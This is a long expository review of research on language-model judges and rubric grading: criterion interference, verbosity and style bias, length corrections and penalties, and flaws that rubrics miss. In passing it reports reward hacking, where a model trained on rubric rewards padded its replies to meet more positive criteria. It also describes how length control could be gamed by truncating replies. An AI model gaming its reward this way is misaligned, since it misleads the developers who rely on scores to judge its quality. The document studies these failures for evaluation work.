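In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had model judges compare pairs of answers to 500 difficult user requests from the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. For each pair, the judge rated the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. Feuer and colleagues then fitted formulas to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings, including versions with squared terms and interactions.

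The ratings left 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. The figure was 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.9% to 60.6% for QwQ-32B, and 70.8% to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. For the last two models, the unexplained share was lower when the judge reasoned first. The criteria also overlapped heavily, with rank correlations between them often above 0.93.

Part of the unexplained variation probably comes from the experiment's design. The judge was prompted to decide how much each criterion should matter for each task, so a single formula couldn't fit all tasks perfectly even if the judge followed the prompt. Ratings that a program couldn't extract were also counted as ties. This happened to 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's ratings, depending on the setup, but to only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's, so failed extraction can't explain much of GPT-4o-mini's 26% unexplained variation.

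The unexplained part may be noise, or it may be a reaction to something that the five criteria leave out. A rubric with a fixed formula removes it in both cases, which would raise sensitivity if that part is mostly noise and lower sensitivity if the judge had noticed a real defect that no criterion covers. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require conversations with known flaws, some of them outside the rubric.

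A judge's overall ranking of chatbots can match its criteria almost perfectly even when many of its individual verdicts do not, because averaging hides the discrepancy. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo-style ratings of whole models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in those ratings.

### Criteria that interfere with each other

In whole-rubric judging, the verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) calls this rubric interference. Its researchers had four open models judge each criterion alone and then in a list of up to ten.

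For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, 88.7% of the individual verdicts stayed the same, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of conversations. If each conversation had ten verdicts, and each verdict independently had an 88.7% chance of staying the same, about 30% of conversations would have no changes. The changes therefore seem to be scattered across many conversations rather than concentrated in a few hard ones. The test set contained only about 50 conversations, so the 36% is imprecise. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, 72.0% of Qwen3-32B's scores stayed the same. The average change grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

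Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed the verdicts. In one example, a model answered a question about business ethics without citing a source. When each criterion was judged alone, the answer scored 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support. When the two were judged together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total even though both separate scores are wrong.

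Interference between criteria does less harm when a developer grades two versions of a conversation with the same list in the same order, because much of the shift in verdicts may be common to both. It does more harm when someone adds a criterion halfway through a project, since verdicts on the old criteria may change even though the conversations haven't.

The proposed remedy, Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), trains a model to judge each criterion in a list as it would judge that criterion alone. The model writes an analysis of every criterion in one reply. A slowly updated copy of the model then processes each analysis given only the relevant criterion. Training moves the model's word probabilities toward the copy's, and a second objective preserves the format of the reply. The training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.

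On ResearchQA, SARA raised the share of conversations with no changed verdicts from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, it also raised this share for the three smaller models, but Qwen3-32B stayed at 36%.

Greater consistency didn't always bring the verdicts closer to those of GPT-4.1, which the researchers used as an outside reference on HealthBench. Verdicts on separate criteria matched GPT-4.1 slightly more often for the two larger models, but verdicts on the full list matched it more often for the two smaller ones. After training, Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 on full lists fell from 77.3% to 73.1%, while the other three models' agreement rose. Some of what the method treats as interference may be useful context, because one criterion can help a judge understand another.

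Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids interference without any training. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric judging for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is less than the number of calls suggests, and the paper's main conclusions were the same with either method. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites an experiment on essay scoring and instruction following in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. For a developer looking for single flaws, these findings favor a short list of criteria, each with its own call and result.

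## Rewards for length and style

A judge can also give a high score for the wrong reason. It may have verbosity bias, a tendency to reward longer replies even when the extra length adds nothing, which the MT-Bench prompt warns against. It may also have style bias, a tendency to reward tone, polish or formatting over substance. Suppose a new version of a chatbot writes longer, friendlier replies but forgets dietary restrictions more often than the old one. A judge with either bias could score the new version higher, and the developer would release it.

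### Telling bias from a fair reward

Longer replies often deserve their higher scores because they contain more of what the user asked for. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation that could easily be mistaken for length bias. Among answers to the same question, the median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of six judges. The answers came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which wrote about 230 characters per answer, and Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote about 520, yet the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. If the judges had rewarded length itself, Sonnet's answers should have scored higher. The correlation probably arose because answers that cover more of the criteria are usually both longer and better.

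With only two models, this comparison can't rule out a small reward for length that better content in the shorter answers happened to offset. A controlled edit is a stricter test, because it changes the length or style and leaves the content alone. For the restaurant recommendation, the edits could look like this:

| Edit to the reply | What the score should do | What a rise would mean |
|---|---|---|
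| Repeat the recommendation in other words | Stay the same or fall slightly | Verbosity bias |
| Add a paragraph about an unrelated subject | Fall | Verbosity bias |
| Add headings, bold text or a warmer tone | Stay the same | Style bias |
| Answer a question that the original reply ignored | Rise | A fair reward for completeness |

Filler makes a reply slightly worse because the user has to read through it to find the useful part. A score that stays the same after padding shows no verbosity bias, but the developer also can't tell from it that replies have become tedious.

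### Early tests and length control

Zheng and colleagues tested verbosity bias in 2023 with 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten with every point repeated. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). The judges always declared a tie when both answers were identical, so the padding caused the preference. The test is small and the judges are long out of date, but the difference between them shows that verbosity bias depends heavily on the model.

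A judge can also penalize short answers too heavily. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji found that evaluators shown deliberately flawed answers rated those with factual errors above those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. They proposed rating several dimensions separately instead of giving one overall score, which significantly improved evaluation by language models, particularly on factual accuracy, but not by crowd workers. This is early evidence for one of the main claims made for rubrics, although separate dimensions are much broader than yes-or-no criteria.

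A developer can exploit verbosity bias without improving a chatbot. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a chatbot's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the chatbot wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own standard replies, which would give a win rate of 50% if nothing changed. Asking the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, while asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

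Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\sigma_\ell}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the general difference in quality between the chatbot $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the length term, $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length, $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the choice. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the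 win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the chatbot if both replies had been equally long. For example, if two models are equally good but the length term is 0.59, the predicted win rate is 64% with the length term and 50% without it.

With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with concise replies to 51.6% with detailed ones. The detailed replies lost almost all of their advantage, but the concise ones stayed 8 points below 50%. Some of that remaining gap may be fair, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out useful information. The correction also brought the benchmark's ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous chatbots. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is only suggestive ($p = 0.07$).

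A developer could also game length control by deliberately cutting off replies to instructions that the chatbot handles badly. Its poor performance would then coincide with short replies, and the regression would attribute it to length. Dubois and colleagues reduced this risk by adding a weak constraint on $\phi$, so that as much of the poor performance as possible is attributed to the model term.

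The correction also treats every effect of length as unwanted. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a judge's preference into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, while information mass is the amount of information in the reply. In the paper's experiments, length affected the verdict through information mass. If the extra information is useful, correcting for length removes some of the reward that a longer reply has earned.

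### Length and style in dialogues

For whole dialogues, we can compare a judge with a rule that always picks the longer transcript. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, using CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had been told to talk for at least 25 minutes. Each conversation has a success score based on the speakers' answers to a survey afterward. One test paired each of the 91 most successful conversations with each of the 35 least successful. A harder test used 1,000 pairs from the whole range whose scores differed by more than 0.1 on a 0–1 scale.

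The same study includes 200 phone calls about booking or changing a flight, in which a caller spoke to one of four AI systems or a human agent. People compared the calls on whether the agent completed the task and how human it sounded. For these calls, the rule picked the shorter one in each pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method chose the better conversation.

| | Strangers, most vs. least successful | Strangers, wider range | Flight calls, task completed | Flight calls, sounds human |
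|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 83.2 (longer) | 61.3 (longer) | 65.0 (shorter) | 60.4 (shorter) |
| Best result from a judge | 94.3 | 66.4 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Worst result from a judge | 50.0 | 50.0 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| Human raters | – | – | 84.2 | 86.7 |

In the harder test with strangers, the best judge beat the length rule by only 5 percentage points. No judge beat the rule on task completion in the flight calls. Züfle and colleagues also reported each judge's result with the best of several prompts, which favors the judges. But the judges were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do much better.

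The best rule differs between the two kinds of conversation, probably because length has a different cause in each. Strangers who enjoy talking keep going, while a booking call gets longer when the agent misunderstands something and the caller has to correct it. A judge that always favored longer dialogues would do well on the first kind, but it would be right about task completion in only 35% of the flight calls. Qwen3-Omni-30B got 38.4% from the audio, which is close to that figure and much worse than guessing. This is consistent with a preference for longer calls, but proving one would require the same judge to score the same call with and without padding.

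The evidence on style is more direct. *Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, which shares its title with Wu and Aji's paper, tested judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on social conversations among several people. The judges' agreement with human raters was only 0.11 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If there were two equally common answers to choose from, judges with those scores would match the humans about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

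Samanta and colleagues then used controlled changes and stress tests to find the cause. The judges could detect extreme changes of topic, but they preferred utterances in the style of an AI assistant to natural dialogue. In effect, they classified style instead of following the conversation. In a group chat about dinner, for example, "not there again, Ana hated it" is a good contribution because it responds to what the group knows, but a judge with this bias might prefer a cheerful paragraph that thanks everyone for their suggestions.

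This makes the steakhouse reply difficult for a direct judge, which rewards the reply's warmth and can miss a fault that depends on an earlier turn. With a separate criterion for the user's diet, the judge has to assess something that tone can't settle, although the halo effect may still influence the verdict. Samanta and colleagues did not test whether a rubric would have helped.

### Padding and formatting under a rubric

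*RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, is the most direct test of how rubrics handle padding. They damaged answers by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting parts of the answer or adding irrelevant text, then measured how scores on HealthBench and WildBench changed with the amount of damage. Reversed statements lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be changed before the score dropped by even 25%.

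The contrast is hard to judge because the slopes and the 25% threshold are different measures. Suppose the slope is the change in a 0–1 score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, and an answer starts with a score of 0.5. A 25% drop would then require reversing about 33% of the sentences on HealthBench, which is not far below the threshold for irrelevant text, and 23% on WildBench. People may also disagree about how much to penalize filler, but a medical answer with a third of its statements reversed is plainly dangerous.

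Sharma and colleagues found the same weakness in a rubric with separate verdicts and in WildBench's direct judge, which uses a checklist but gives only one overall score. Both were too lenient about irrelevant text, but they didn't reward it, since the scores eventually fell. The results don't show which method is better at noticing irrelevant text, though they do show that using separate criteria doesn't guarantee that a grader will penalize it enough.

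Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, tested whether their rubrics reward length. The rubrics are yes-or-no checks on the analysis in Chinese financial reports, such as whether a report on an oil company compares it with named competitors. They made 30 reports by AI research agents about 40% longer each, either by adding text from another field of research or by duplicating paragraphs. The table shows the change in score, on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to regrading the unchanged report, with 95% confidence intervals.

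| Added text | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge | GPT-6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, but with only 30 reports the experiment could rule out only effects above about 3 points. In the full set of 980, longer reports scored higher, and the trend implies that a report 40% longer would gain 3.1 points from DeepSeek and 1.9 from GPT-6-luna. Three of the four intervals include the corresponding gain, so a modest reward for length remains possible.

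The grading procedure probably offers some protection against filler. The judge first selects the passages relevant to each question, a program retrieves them, and the judge then checks the criteria using only those passages. The judge would rarely select text from another field of research, but it might select a vague paragraph on the right subject. Wang and colleagues did not test that kind of filler, which is the kind chatbots are most likely to write.

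In the opposite test, deleting every passage that answered one question lowered the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek as the judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna, on a 0–1 scale. Scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges graded an unchanged report twice. The drop therefore came from the missing content and not simply from the shorter report, as it should if the rubric rewards completeness fairly.

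Some rubrics favor longer or better-formatted answers, because a model that writes rubrics can easily include criteria for things the user doesn't need. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, designed a method to remove such criteria. For each proposed criterion, a model writes an answer that meets it, then edits that answer to no longer meet it. The model also writes the best answer it can that doesn't meet the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. The method keeps the criterion only if the version that meets it is better in both pairs.

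In one example, the question is which of four numbers is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. The method rejects the criterion because a one-sentence answer can explain that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and splitting that sentence into two steps makes it no better. The criterion would look useful if the only test were to remove the steps from an answer that has them, because that leaves a bare "(C)", which is worse.

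To test resistance to style, Yang and colleagues used answers from RM-Bench, pairing a concise good answer with a bad one that was equally concise, longer, or longer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Accuracy generally fell when the bad answer was longer or formatted, most sharply on chat and safety questions. It fell less with their filtered rubrics than with rubrics that a model had written in one pass. The paper calls the one-pass rubrics "Direct", but the experiment compares two kinds of rubric and doesn't include a direct judge.

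Style bias therefore depends heavily on how the criteria are produced. A model that writes a checklist can include items that favor long, tidy answers, and even a perfectly accurate judge will then reward those answers.

### Why positive criteria favor longer text

A rubric with only positive criteria can favor length even if every criterion is reasonable. Suppose each paragraph of a reply has a probability $p$ of satisfying any given criterion, independently of the others. After $n$ paragraphs, the expected share of criteria that the reply meets is

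$$E[S] = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, a reply of 5 paragraphs would meet 41% of the criteria, one of 10 would meet 65%, and one of 20 would meet 88%. Each new paragraph adds less, but none lowers the score. Ordinary text is less random than this, and a good writer would choose paragraphs the user needs. The formula describes a chatbot that includes everything that might be relevant.

The restaurant rubric shows the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the assistant recommends eight restaurants in a friendly tone. All are quiet and within the user's budget and neighborhood, but seven are steakhouses and only one is vegetarian. A lenient judge might pass the diet criterion because a suitable restaurant is on the list, even though the user would have to check up to eight menus to find it. The reply would then lose only the point reserved for replies that name a single restaurant, and would score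 11/12, or 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the steakhouse alone.

Using rubric scores as the training reward makes this problem more serious, because training then reinforces whatever raises the scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model through such training. Its average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and its replies to HealthBench conversations grew from 2,067 to 3,444. Across 4,000 replies, longer ones met far more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was almost unrelated to whether replies met criteria that require something to be absent. According to the paper, longer replies also make more claims, each of which could be wrong. The correlations with length don't prove that the positive criteria caused the growth, but they match what the formula predicts.

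Yang and colleagues also trained models with rubric rewards and tested them on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for reply length. Training with the team's own rubrics raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.3 points before the correction and 9.5 after it. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained 8.5 points before and 3.9 after, so the correction removed about half of the apparent improvement in both models. Qwen3-4B gained almost the same amount either way, 3.5 points before and 3.8 after, so training with rubrics does not always lead to longer replies.

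### Negative criteria

One remedy is to add criteria that subtract points, as HealthBench does. These penalties work well when the rubric's author can name the bad behavior in advance. Filler is harder to cover because it can be about anything. For example, a penalty for unnecessary advice about medication won't apply to an unnecessary history of the disease.

Negative criteria may also have little effect in practice. Those in *RubricAtlas* describe poor substitutes for the required analysis, such as comparing a company with the industry average instead of named competitors. DeepSeek found such a substitution in 262 of 25,164 verdicts (about 1.0%), and GPT-6-luna in 151 (about 0.6%). The two judges gave the same verdict 99% of the time, but mostly because both nearly always found no problem. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.39, compared with 0.71 for the positive criteria.

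Judges can also misread a criterion's direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues, reversed the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the reply unchanged. An accurate judge should then reverse its verdict, but the judge did so in only 16.8% of cases for replies by Gemma and 32.2% for replies by LLaMA. A judge that overlooks the reversal could easily deduct points from a reply for a fault it avoided, although reversing a criterion isn't quite the same as writing a negative one.

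### A criterion for concision

A rubric can also include a criterion for concision, such as "contains no material that the user doesn't need". This covers every kind of filler, but a yes-or-no verdict lowers the score by the same amount whether the reply has one unnecessary sentence or twenty. In a rubric with eleven equally weighted criteria, one of them for concision, failing that one lowers the score by 1/11, or about 0.09. If the extra text satisfies one criterion that the reply would otherwise fail, the score stays the same, and if it satisfies two, the score rises.

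Giving the concision criterion more weight or a graded scale would strengthen the penalty for length, but could also make the rubric favor brief replies that don't help. In the tool-use benchmark by Gholami and colleagues, a model that often failed to complete users' requests finished first, and the benchmark's efficiency scores may help explain why. A developer who adds a concision criterion should therefore also check its result separately from the total score.

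### Adjusting scores for length

Another approach leaves the criteria alone and charges for length afterward. HealthBench Professional, a version of the benchmark for clinical work, introduced a simple formula that *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies to HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult conversations:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score before adjustment, $\ell$ is the length of the reply in characters, and $c$ is the penalty per character. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 0.029 on HealthBench Professional and by 0.078 on HealthBench Hard.

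These length penalties can reverse a ranking. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 on HealthBench Hard for KMed-31B and GPT-5.6 Sol, both answering without extended reasoning. The scores before adjustment were calculated from the average lengths and the formula.

| | KMed-31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | about 4,100 | about 1,700 |
| Score before adjustment | about 41.7 | about 38.9 |
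| Change due to length | about −16.5 | about +2.4 |
| Score after adjustment | 25.3 | 41.2 |

KMed-31B leads by about 3 points before the adjustment and trails by 16 after it. The rubric verdicts are the same in both rows, so the choice of $c$ determines which model scores higher. A fixed penalty per character also ignores content, so a necessary warning lowers the score as much as a repeated one of the same length.

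A developer who shortens replies to avoid the length penalty can easily cut too much. *MDIA* (2026), a system in which several AI agents work together on medical questions, averaged 0.47 on replies under 2,000 characters because those replies left out content the rubric required. Replies between 2,000 and 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers then set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and told the system to cut introductions and filler but keep details such as doses and warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the penalty by about 0.047 under the formula. The penalty did encourage shorter replies in this case, but the developers still had to specify what to keep.

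The formula also gives a bonus to very short replies, so an empty reply that gained and lost no rubric points would score 0.16 on HealthBench Hard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) limits such a bonus by keeping the score at zero for any reply with a safety-critical error, however short. Its reference length is the median of ten models' replies at each level of the benchmark (1,151 characters for its standardized cases) rather than a fixed 2,000 characters. This makes the adjustment fairer across tasks of different sizes, although the median may be too long if all the models write too much.

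No single length penalty would work for whole dialogues, because longer conversations were better between the strangers in CANDOR but worse in the flight calls. A developer would have to estimate the right penalty for each kind of conversation from human ratings. An easier first step is to pad a few dozen of the chatbot's own dialogues with on-topic filler and check whether the judge scores them higher.

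## Where rubrics miss what a direct reading catches

A direct judge that simply reads the conversation might notice a problem that a rubric passes over. Apart from dilution, where a flaw lowers one verdict but barely moves the total, a rubric can miss a flaw for four reasons:

| Reason | How it could happen with the vegetarian user |
|---|---|
| No criterion covers the flaw | The rubric checks budget, noise and tone, but not diet |
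| The flaw is visible only in the whole | The judge checks each claim in the reply (quiet, affordable, takes bookings), and every claim is true |
| The judge doesn't follow the criterion | The rubric mentions diet, but the judge passes the reply because it is warm and helpful |
| The criterion is bad | The rubric rewards well-known restaurants, and the steakhouse is famous |

### No criterion for the flaw

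The most detailed example comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which studied a company's own product, an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The assistant searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and applies dietary restrictions, and it should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A program generated the test conversations, which had five to nine customer messages each.

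A model judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on three criteria: intent, brand voice and personalization. It could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic check, the release gate, decided whether the conversation counted as a failure.

Human reviewers then read the conversations in full. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic system had captured two. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the gate had failed none of the conversations. The gate didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so a conversation could fail all three of the judge's criteria and still pass the gate. The gate's results therefore don't show that the judge missed the defects.

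A defect has to get through three steps before a developer hears about it. The judge has to notice it, the rubric has to record it, and the gate has to act on it. The logs of 220 conversations show what happened at each step:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The judge wrote a bug note on 125 conversations, and 114 of the notes described a problem with order confirmation or the cart |
| Recording | The judge filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice |
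| Acting | The gate failed none of the 220 conversations |

The rubric gave the judge no better criterion for these problems. Of the 30 recurring problems the reviewers found across all batches, half concerned keeping track of the order, guardrails such as the confirmation step, recovery from misunderstandings, or safety, and the rubric covered none of these. In one test, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and asks to confirm the order anyway. The assistant should raise the allergy before placing the order. The judge filed this case under brand voice too, so a developer who read only the scores might have rewritten the assistant's greetings.

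The free-text note is close to a direct reading because the judge could write down whatever seemed wrong. The note therefore included problems that the same model could not record in its three scores.

Zhang, Wang and Lei sorted the notes by keyword but did not report how many described real defects. In a separate check, two people independently read 80 test conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so together they found defects in 16. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. At that rate, it would have written notes on about 45 of these 80, including at least 29 where neither person found a defect. The 80 conversations may come from different test runs, and each person missed defects that the other found. Still, the judge probably raised many false alarms, and a gate that acted on every note would have blocked many good conversations.

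The paper also rates the judge's detection of defects as "medium" for faults visible in a single turn, such as an invented statistic, "very low" for confirmation problems, and close to none for faults that depend on the whole session. But 105 of the 125 notes were about confirmation or other guardrails, so the ratings seem to describe what the system reported as a failure, and the judge may have detected much more.

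A developer might hope to correct a gate's failure rate for the defects it misses. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical screening:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the estimated share of defective conversations, $p$ is the share of all conversations the gate fails, $s_e$ is the share of defective conversations it fails, and $s_p$ is the share of sound conversations it passes. If a gate fails 10% of conversations, catches 20% of the defective ones and never fails a sound one, the estimate is 50%. A gate that passes everything has $p = 0$, $s_e = 0$ and $s_p = 1$, so the formula gives 0/0 and the gate's results can't be used to estimate the number of defects.

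Zhang, Wang and Lei recommend adding the four missing criteria and connecting them to the gate. They predict that the judge would then correctly label the problems it already detects but would find few new problems that depend on several turns. They have not tested this prediction, and all their data come from one assistant and from test scenarios that deliberately include many difficult orders. Still, any fixed rubric could fail in the same basic way, because its author has to decide what to check before seeing what goes wrong. A developer can guard against this with little effort by keeping an open-ended question about other problems and having a person read a sample of the answers.

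### Flaws visible only in the whole

Checking a reply piece by piece can miss a flaw that isn't in any of the pieces. Omissions are the simplest example, since every statement in an incomplete answer can be true.

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with factual questions that had reference answers. The judge had to decide whether the reference fully supported, partly supported or did not support a candidate answer. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. Three of the designs were:

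- *Atomic*: split the candidate answer into single claims and check each one against the reference.
- *Holistic*: assess the answer as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting it.
- *Reference-based*: split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covers each one.

A fourth design combined the two kinds of splitting. Each design used one call and produced one label, and all the prompts were about equally detailed, so the level of detail is unlikely to explain differences in their results.

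Each of the three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidate answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. In both, the other candidate contained only the first half of the correct answers. In TruthfulQA, the other candidate was a false answer, typically a common misconception. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

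| Dataset and design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASQA** | | | | |
| Atomic | 77.8 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| Holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 81.0 |
| Reference-based | 97.5 | 93.3 | 86.8 | – |
| **QAMPARI** | | | | |
| Atomic | 97.5 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| Holistic | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Reference-based | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.8 | – |
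| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Atomic | 97.5 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.5 |
| Holistic | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Reference-based | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 | – |

The holistic judge beat the atomic one on both datasets with incomplete answers, and by a wide margin on ASQA. With the atomic design, GPT-4.1 scored 56.5% on ASQA, only 6.5 points above what a judge would score by accepting every answer. It recognized 16% of the incomplete answers, compared with 46.5% when it judged each answer as a whole. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answer contains a false claim, the atomic design was level or slightly ahead, and its lead was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet.

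Telling the atomic judge to consider completeness didn't solve the problem. In a smaller ASQA test with Opus, it still scored 78%, while three wordings of the holistic prompt scored between 88% and 94%.

The reference-based results complicate the case for holistic judging. On ASQA, scoring against a list of what the answer should contain beat the overall reading by 12.5 to 21.3 points. A good instance-specific rubric is this kind of list, because its author starts from what the user needs. A rubric is weak when its checks come from the reply instead. For example, the statements about the steakhouse could all pass a check for accuracy.

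A list of required content can also be too strict. Zhang relabeled 60 of the answers and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. Against those labels, the atomic judge beat the holistic one by one or two answers with each of three judge models, and the reference-based judge came last. In another test, on answers that two Claude models had written freely, the reference-based judge accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers. Some of the rejected answers may have been incomplete, but this design is likely to reject many answers that users would find adequate.

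*Time to REFLECT* tested a different kind of splitting by varying how much of an AI research agent's work the judge scored at once. Its researchers planted single errors in the work. A holistic judge scored the agent's full reasoning record or full report, and a fine-grained judge scored one step or passage. Each judge scored both with and without a rubric. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the damaged version scored below the original, with ties counted as misses.

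| Material and judge | Whole, no rubric | Whole, rubric | One part, no rubric | One part, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning record** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6 | 0.7 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| **Final report** | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
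| GPT-5.4 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |

The rubric helped every judge on final reports but none on single reasoning steps. On those steps, the two strong judges detected almost the same share of errors with and without it, but Qwen3-32B detected 34.3% when it gave an overall score and 21.4% when it used the rubric on the same material.

Scoring one part at a time helped in every row, but *Time to REFLECT* also found that some errors were easier to detect from the whole. A judge could tell from a single step or passage that an agent had stopped making progress, left out evidence or written badly. Shallow reflection and reports that drifted off topic were clearer when the judge saw everything, since each paragraph of such a report can be good by itself. The paper's introduction also says that fine-grained judging is especially helpful for structural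 failures that run across several stages, which doesn't entirely fit this division.

The fine-grained judge also had an easier task because it had the edited step or passage in view, and the paper attributes part of its advantage to this. A developer with real conversations doesn't know where the flaw is. Scoring every passage separately would create many more chances for false alarms, and the experiment did not count false alarms.

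Neither study used ordinary chat. The answers in Zhang's study were short and came with a reference, while the research agents' records were much longer than most conversations. The size of the gaps probably won't carry over to ordinary chat, but the reason for them should. For example, a judge that scored each turn of the vegetarian dialogue separately could pass all six. An evaluator using a rubric can still give the judge the whole conversation for each criterion.

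### A judge that doesn't follow the criterion

A rubric with the right criteria can still fail if the judge does not apply them as written. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed HealthBench criteria, only 16.8% of the judge's verdicts on Gemma's replies and 32.2% on LLaMA's changed to match. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

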